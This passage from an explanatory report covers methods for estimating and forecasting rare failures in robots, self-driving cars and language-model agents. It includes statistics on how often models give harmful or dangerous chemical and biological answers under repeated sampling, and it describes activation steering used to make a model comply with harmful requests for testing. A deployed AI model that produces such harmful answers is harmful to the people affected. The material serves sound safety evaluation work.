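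In this example, the tester already knows that fog is dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had a program learn which conditions are dangerous from weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing. After 300,000 training runs, it fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose. To find a failure, they drew many random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

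| | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to find a failure, standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, simulated driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, standing | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the typical savings were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for standing. In the last two rows, the aim was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. Estimating the rate takes many more runs than finding one failure, because the tester has to sample every important kind of failure.

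For these estimates, Uesato and colleagues chose starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. If two poses are equally common and have predicted risks of 1% and 0.01%, the test uses the riskier one ten times as often and gives each of its failures a tenth of the weight. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being chosen.

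*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended importance sampling to traffic, where danger depends on what several drivers do from moment to moment. The researchers trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments. Most moments in traffic are harmless and provide no information about crashes, so the researchers used only the critical ones for training. For a simulated two-lane highway, they discarded 99.8% of the time steps.

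On that highway, each test was a 400-metre drive. The trained traffic raised the crash rate from about 1 in 6 million drives to 1 in 300. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of drives needed fell only about 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 drives would have been enough.

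The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million for each. Because the other vehicles were virtual, these tests could not show whether the car's sensors would detect real ones. The method also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, which are two of the six layers in a scheme Feng and colleagues cite for describing driving scenarios. It did not vary the other four, one of which includes weather.

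Researchers can also use importance sampling on a language model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

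To avoid generating so many answers, they altered the model's internal activity to make it comply more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results. They could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually have included no harmful ones. They also found that ordinary rewording of a prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to others that mean the same thing.

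### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting works without knowing in advance which conditions are dangerous, but the tester needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the standard formula, which breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

Each $F$ is a closer call than the one before, and the last, $F_L$, is the failure itself. For a robot that mustn't hit anything, the stages might go as follows:

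1. The tester runs 1,000 random trips. In the closest 100, the robot comes within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.
2. The tester makes small random changes to those 100 trips and keeps only versions that still come within 40 centimetres, until there are 1,000. The closest 100 now come within 20 centimetres.
3. The tester does the same from 20 centimetres, and the closest 100 come within 8.
4. Of 1,000 trips that come within 8 centimetres, 50 end in a collision.

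The estimated probability of a collision is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05$, or 1 in 20,000. The estimate took about 4,000 trips. Random testing would produce an average of 0.2 collisions in that many trips. If each stage keeps a tenth of the trips, estimating the probability of a failure ten times rarer takes only one more stage. The stages also show how quickly the safety margin runs out, which a failure rate alone doesn't show.

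Splitting can't start without a graded measure. Uesato and colleagues did not use it because their tests recorded only whether the agent had failed.

### Forecasting from the closest calls

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also measured how close a system comes to failure, but they extrapolated instead of producing more failures. They used the chance that a prompt leads to a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt can have a small elicitation probability even if the model refuses every time a tester tries it. The method has three steps:

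1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt in a test set, and convert it to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to forecast the highest score in a much larger set.

On this line, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$, or 1%, for 10,000 prompts and 10% for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

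Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of whether Anthropic models would give dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

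The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how it can fail when a small test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind, a set of 250 has a 78% chance of including none, while 100,000 prompts in real use will include about 100. The line then describes only the safer kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum also used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

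Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can fix this if a system's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They instead trained the system itself so that its worst cases would follow the line. In a small grid world with rare traps, this cut the squared error in forecasts of an agent's behaviour 14-fold, but simply training the agent to do its task better helped about as much. The test still shows that the method can work for agents that act over many steps, provided each task has a graded score.

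### Precise estimates that miss a whole region

All these methods concentrate on some failures, so they can overlook others. Suppose the robot in the fog example also fails whenever it meets strong glare, which happens on one trip in 1,000, independently of fog. Its true failure rate would then be about 0.12%, six times the earlier figure. A tester who doesn't know about glare still puts fog on half of 1,000 trips and leaves glare at its natural frequency.

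There is a 61% chance that no clear trip in the test has glare. The estimate is then about 0.02%, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. If one clear trip does have glare, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 0.22%. The method is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a figure that is much too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns about the same problem in language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the altered model produces many more failures.

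Splitting can also miss a region when there are several separate ways to fail. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the samples can become trapped in one part of the space. If glare makes the robot fail without any close calls, the early stages may discard the trips that lead to that failure. Kanjilal and Bect's method keeps samples from several directions at each stage.

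A failure predictor can miss failures if the weaker agents failed for different reasons than the final one. Early versions of a robot might fall because they are clumsy, and the final version only because of a rare sensor fault. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in such cases. They suggest also running ordinary random tests and relying on those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In the glare example, 10,000 ordinary trips would produce about 12 failures instead of the 2 expected from the low estimate, so the tester would notice that the estimate was wrong.

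More runs don't help if the simulator is wrong, and a search for failures leads to unusual situations, where developers have the least data for checking the simulator. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one pilot suddenly swerved towards another aircraft. Real pilots would have received an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator left out, so such manoeuvres are even rarer than the simulations indicated. Simulator errors can also make a system look safer than it is. If fog occurs on one trip in 200, the robot's failure rate from fog is 0.1%, but a test with fog set at one trip in 1,000 will give 0.02%, even if it is perfectly executed.

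### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard does not prescribe one method or one failure rate for every vehicle.

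Adaptive stress testing can find unknown hazards, and importance sampling can then estimate the risk they pose. Neither can estimate how many unknown hazards remain, because both depend on what the simulator includes. That still requires driving in natural conditions, where the $3/n$ rule applies again. If the target is no more than one new kind of hazard per million miles, the car has to cover about 3 million miles without meeting one.

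Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods, and recommend rules that can change as evidence accumulates. California regulators, who can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, could follow this advice by relaxing the limits as the fleet completes more miles without serious failures.

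## Predicting the breaking point from easier tests and early signs

Sweeps and failure searches find a cliff by making the system fail. When failures are dangerous or runs are expensive, a tester would rather predict the breaking point from tests the system still passes, or from early signs of trouble.

### Extrapolating from short tasks

The simplest prediction uses per-step reliability. Mittal advises teams to measure it on their own tasks, work out how many steps the agent can complete, and plan for fewer, because errors became more frequent later in long runs. This works if reliability changes slowly as tasks get longer, but short tests can't show whether it does.

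Suppose two agents both get 99.5% of steps right. The first keeps this up however long the task is, so it completes $H$ steps with probability $0.995^H$. The second also has to remember what it has done, and it usually loses track after about 24 steps. Its success rate is

$$\frac{0.995^H}{1+e^{(H-24)/2}}$$

| Steps | Constant reliability | Loses track near 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
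| 4 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| 16 | 92.3% | 90.6% |
| 32 | 85.2% | 1.5% |

By the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, a tester would need more than 5 million runs of each agent to tell them apart at 8 steps, about 4,400 at 16, and only a handful at 32. Checking whether repeated runs agree, as researchers did with METR's results, wouldn't help, because both agents succeed on nearly all short runs.

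On Mittal's hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B behaved like the second agent. Its result at 8 steps did not indicate that it would collapse at 16. Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. On seven-turn office tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice what compounding predicted.

Even if reliability is constant, small errors in measuring it grow as the projection gets longer. An agent that succeeds in 96 of 100 runs at 8 steps has a true success rate between about 90% and 98%. Projected to 64 steps, that range becomes 44% to 88%.

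A tester can learn more by giving the agent a ready-made history of 31 correct steps and asking only for the next one. This can reveal a memory limit near 24 steps while running the agent for only one step. The test may overestimate the agent's ability, because Sinha and colleagues found that models do better after an error-free history than after their own mistakes.

### How much real use lies beyond a known limit

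Once tests have found a limit, a company can estimate how often its users' requests will exceed it. Rameshkumar and colleagues did this for their graph and proof puzzles, whose difficulty depends on the lookahead, or how many steps ahead a model must look to choose its next step. They treated every pair of points in a real network as a possible question and calculated its lookahead. When a network was too large, they sampled the starting points.

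Reasoning models start to collapse on path-finding questions near a lookahead of 100. In one large knowledge graph, only about 1% of the possible questions have a higher lookahead, and the same was true of a combined set of 24 other real networks.

On proof puzzles, performance collapsed at about 16 to 32, which are only the 50th and 75th percentiles in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs. If the same limit applies to real proofs, between a quarter and half of them are too hard for these models.

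The proof estimate is rough because Rameshkumar and colleagues used the number of lines in each proof as a stand-in for lookahead, and some lines are much harder than others. The 1% estimate for graphs may be too low, because models fail at shorter lookaheads when there are more branches. In these networks, a quarter of the points have about seven or more branches, and some have thousands. People also don't choose questions evenly from all possible pairs. Even if the 1% is right, someone who asks 100 such questions has a 63% chance of asking at least one that is too hard.

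A company needs to know how often each level of difficulty occurs, not just the average difficulty. The warehouse robot in the imaginary sweep succeeded in about 98% of runs with 20 obstacles, 88% with 30 and 9% with 50. If 70% of its work is among 20 obstacles, 25% among 30 and 5% among 50, it succeeds about 91% of the time, and more than half of its failures happen among 50 obstacles. If a busy season raises the share of work among 50 obstacles to 15% and lowers the share among 20 to 60%, overall success falls to 82%, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

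### Predicting success from the abilities a task requires

Counting steps or obstacles doesn't help with a new kind of task, which may be hard for other reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks from 0 to "5 or more" on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

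For example, a well-known psychology puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One scale, "volume", accounts for compounding, as in a question of ten simple additions that must all be right.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

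They trained a statistical model to predict success from the ratings and from how hard each answer was to guess. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares this model with a small language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler method based on the question's words.

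| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings' advantage was greatest on questions least like the training questions. They still ranked one pair in four wrongly on new benchmarks, and did worse for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

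Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. The 2025 paper gives a matching figure for GPT-4o, but as an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

Demand ratings are less useful for finding a cliff that no test has reached. The collection has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models' success rates on those were still well above zero. The prediction method, a random forest, averages the results of similar past questions, so it can't project a decline beyond the hardest questions in its training data. The ratings also cover only text questions, not robot tasks, and few require an agent to interact with its surroundings.

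Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended this kind of prediction to coding agents. They estimated each agent's chance of success as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+s-b)}}$$

where $m$ is the ability of the language model, $s$ is the contribution of the software around it, and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. They predicted $b$ from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution.

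On new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84. On two benchmarks left out of training, the best version scored 0.70 and 0.74. Fitting the formula to the agents' actual results on those benchmarks gave 0.91, so most of the gap came from misjudging how hard the new tasks were. Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

In real use, nobody has a correct solution before the agent starts. Predictions made from the task description alone had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.79 on new tasks in familiar benchmarks. That may be good enough to choose which tasks to test first, but is too low to decide which ones an agent can do unsupervised.

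### Warning signs during a run

An operator may not need to predict a cliff if each failing run gives enough warning to stop that run. Song and Cai compared the agent's written record of its simulated world with the true state at every step. They counted the record as failed when its average agreement with the true state over a short window dropped below one half.

In 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs analysed, depending on the environment and model, the record failed before the agent's first invalid action. The median lead was two steps. In most of the other runs, the record failed at the same step as the first invalid action. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main puzzle, agreement fell from 84% three steps before the invalid action to 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps.

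Two steps is enough time for software to pause an agent, but rarely enough for a person to read the record and decide what to do. Even a pause may come too late. The simulator recognises an invalid action, such as opening a cupboard without the key, but an agent with a wrong record can first take valid actions that do harm, such as shipping the wrong box. Song and Cai didn't measure the time between the record failing and the first harmful action.

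Song and Cai also had access to the true state of the environment, which an operator usually lacks. A warehouse agent could recheck a few shelves after every step and compare them with its record, though this would take time. Song and Cai analysed only collapsed runs, so nobody knows how often the same sign would appear in runs that succeed.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an alarm goes off in 75% of failing runs and 5% of successful ones. If 2% of runs fail, 1,000 runs produce 15 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If half fail, they produce 375 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The alarm is therefore least reliable while the system is working well, which is when an operator most needs advance warning.

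De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, did control the false-alarm rate. They studied small language models that sometimes repeat the same text until they run out of room. As alarms, they used simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, and they set each one to go off on at most 5% of a separate set of normal answers.

For two of the three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 3 to 5 seconds, which again suits an automatic stop better than a manual one. For the third model, the median alarm came after the repetition had started.

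In one of the models, the classifiers' AUROC for whole answers was above 0.96 wherever the researchers read the internal activity. But the share of the last 256 tokens before the repetition that the classifiers flagged varied sevenfold across those places. A classifier with a high AUROC can therefore still raise the alarm too late to prevent the repetition.

Stopping or correcting an agent can also do harm. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that clicked on the address bar instead of the departure field, then noticed and corrected the mistake by itself. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when stepping in helps:

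$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the run would otherwise fail, $r$ is the chance that stepping in rescues a failing run, and $d$ is the chance that it ruins one that would have succeeded. If $r$ is 20% and $d$ is 10%, stepping in helps only when the chance of failure is above one third. In the example where 2% of runs fail, only 23% of the alarms are correct, so acting on all of them would rescue about three runs and ruin about five.

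In the paper's experiments, corrections worsened the performance of agents that usually succeeded, sometimes catastrophically. Even under favourable conditions, the gains were only about 1 to 3 percentage points. A small pilot that measured $r$ and $d$ correctly predicted whether corrections would help, so developers can run a similar pilot before letting an alarm trigger corrections automatically.

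### Slower recovery near a critical point

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a more general warning sign, which a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer and colleagues made widely known. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a critical point, like a ball in a bowl that is becoming shallower. In principle, an observer could detect this "critical slowing down" without knowing where the critical point is.

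In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-kt}$ after time $t$, where $k$ is the recovery rate. With random disturbances of strength $\sigma$, the system's fluctuations have a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2k}$$

according to *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025). If $k$ falls from 1 to 0.1 per hour, the share of a disturbance that remains after an hour rises from 37% to 90%, and the variance becomes ten times larger. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and for successive measurements that become more alike.

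The sign suits systems that drift slowly towards a point where their stable state disappears. One large random shock can also tip a system, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that such transitions may be impossible to detect in advance.

The sign can also appear when no critical point is near. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that changing, correlated noise alone can raise both measures. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) finds that memory in a system can slow its recovery even when it is far from any tipping point. This matters for AI agents because they carry a record of earlier steps.

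Past successes at spotting the sign may be misleading too. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that could collapse purely by chance. When they selected only those that did, common warning signs gave more false positives than usual. Song and Cai's analysis has a similar weakness.

In a simulated case in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance alarm set to catch 90% of transitions had a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Learned detectors can give earlier warnings, but *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports that they are still prone to false positives, especially in cases unlike their training data. A cliff in a new setting will probably differ from that data.

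No published test seems to have measured whether AI agents recover more slowly as they approach a cliff. The closest is *World Model Science* (2026), which raised the stress on agents in a puzzle and predicted their collapse from the stress level with an AUROC of 0.979. Because the testers set that level themselves, the result shows that harder conditions caused more failures, not that the agents showed warning signs beforehand. A direct test would put one small error into an agent's record at each level of difficulty and count the steps until the agent repaired it.

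The idea applies better to a shared help desk than to a single agent. Suppose one remote operator can handle 30 requests an hour and has a backlog of 10.

| New requests per hour | Average time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| 15 | 40 minutes |
| 27 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 29 | 10 hours |

If backlogs take longer and longer to clear, the company can see that its fleet is outgrowing its support team. That trend would give no warning of a power cut that makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

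### Releasing in stages

When prediction fails, a company can still limit the harm by releasing a system in small stages. The warehouse robot's fitted curve gives success rates of about 98% with 20 obstacles, 96% with 25, 88% with 30 and 45% with 40. If the operator raises the limit by 5 obstacles at a time and runs 40 trips at each level, about 5 trips fail at 30 obstacles, which is a reason to stop. If the operator goes straight from 20 to 40, about 22 fail. Small steps give less protection if success falls from 100% to zero between two levels, so it is safer to try each new level with one robot first.

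A company can also start with shadow operation, in which the system chooses what it would do while a person stays in control. This safely tests how the system responds to real surroundings. However, because the person's actions determine what happens next, the system rarely faces the situations that its own mistakes would create. An agent that drifts further off course with every step could look reliable in shadow operation and fail when it acts alone.

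California stages the release of self-driving cars through separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and commercial deployment. If problems arise in a new district or with a larger fleet, regulators can now restrict that part of the service without banning all of it.

Waymo's remote staff fell behind on requests from its cars during the San Francisco power cut, which shows why the stages have to include the people who support the cars. In the earlier example, a power cut raised demand to 600 requests an hour for a team that can answer 300. With half as many cars, the same event would have produced about 300 requests an hour, which the team could barely handle.

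The company in that example can keep the fleet small, hire more staff or reduce the number of requests per car. Before each expansion, it can rehearse a surge by having many cars send help requests at the same time. While the fleet is still small, an operator can also practise pausing the service and bringing cars back in groups, which is how Waymo ended its own emergency.
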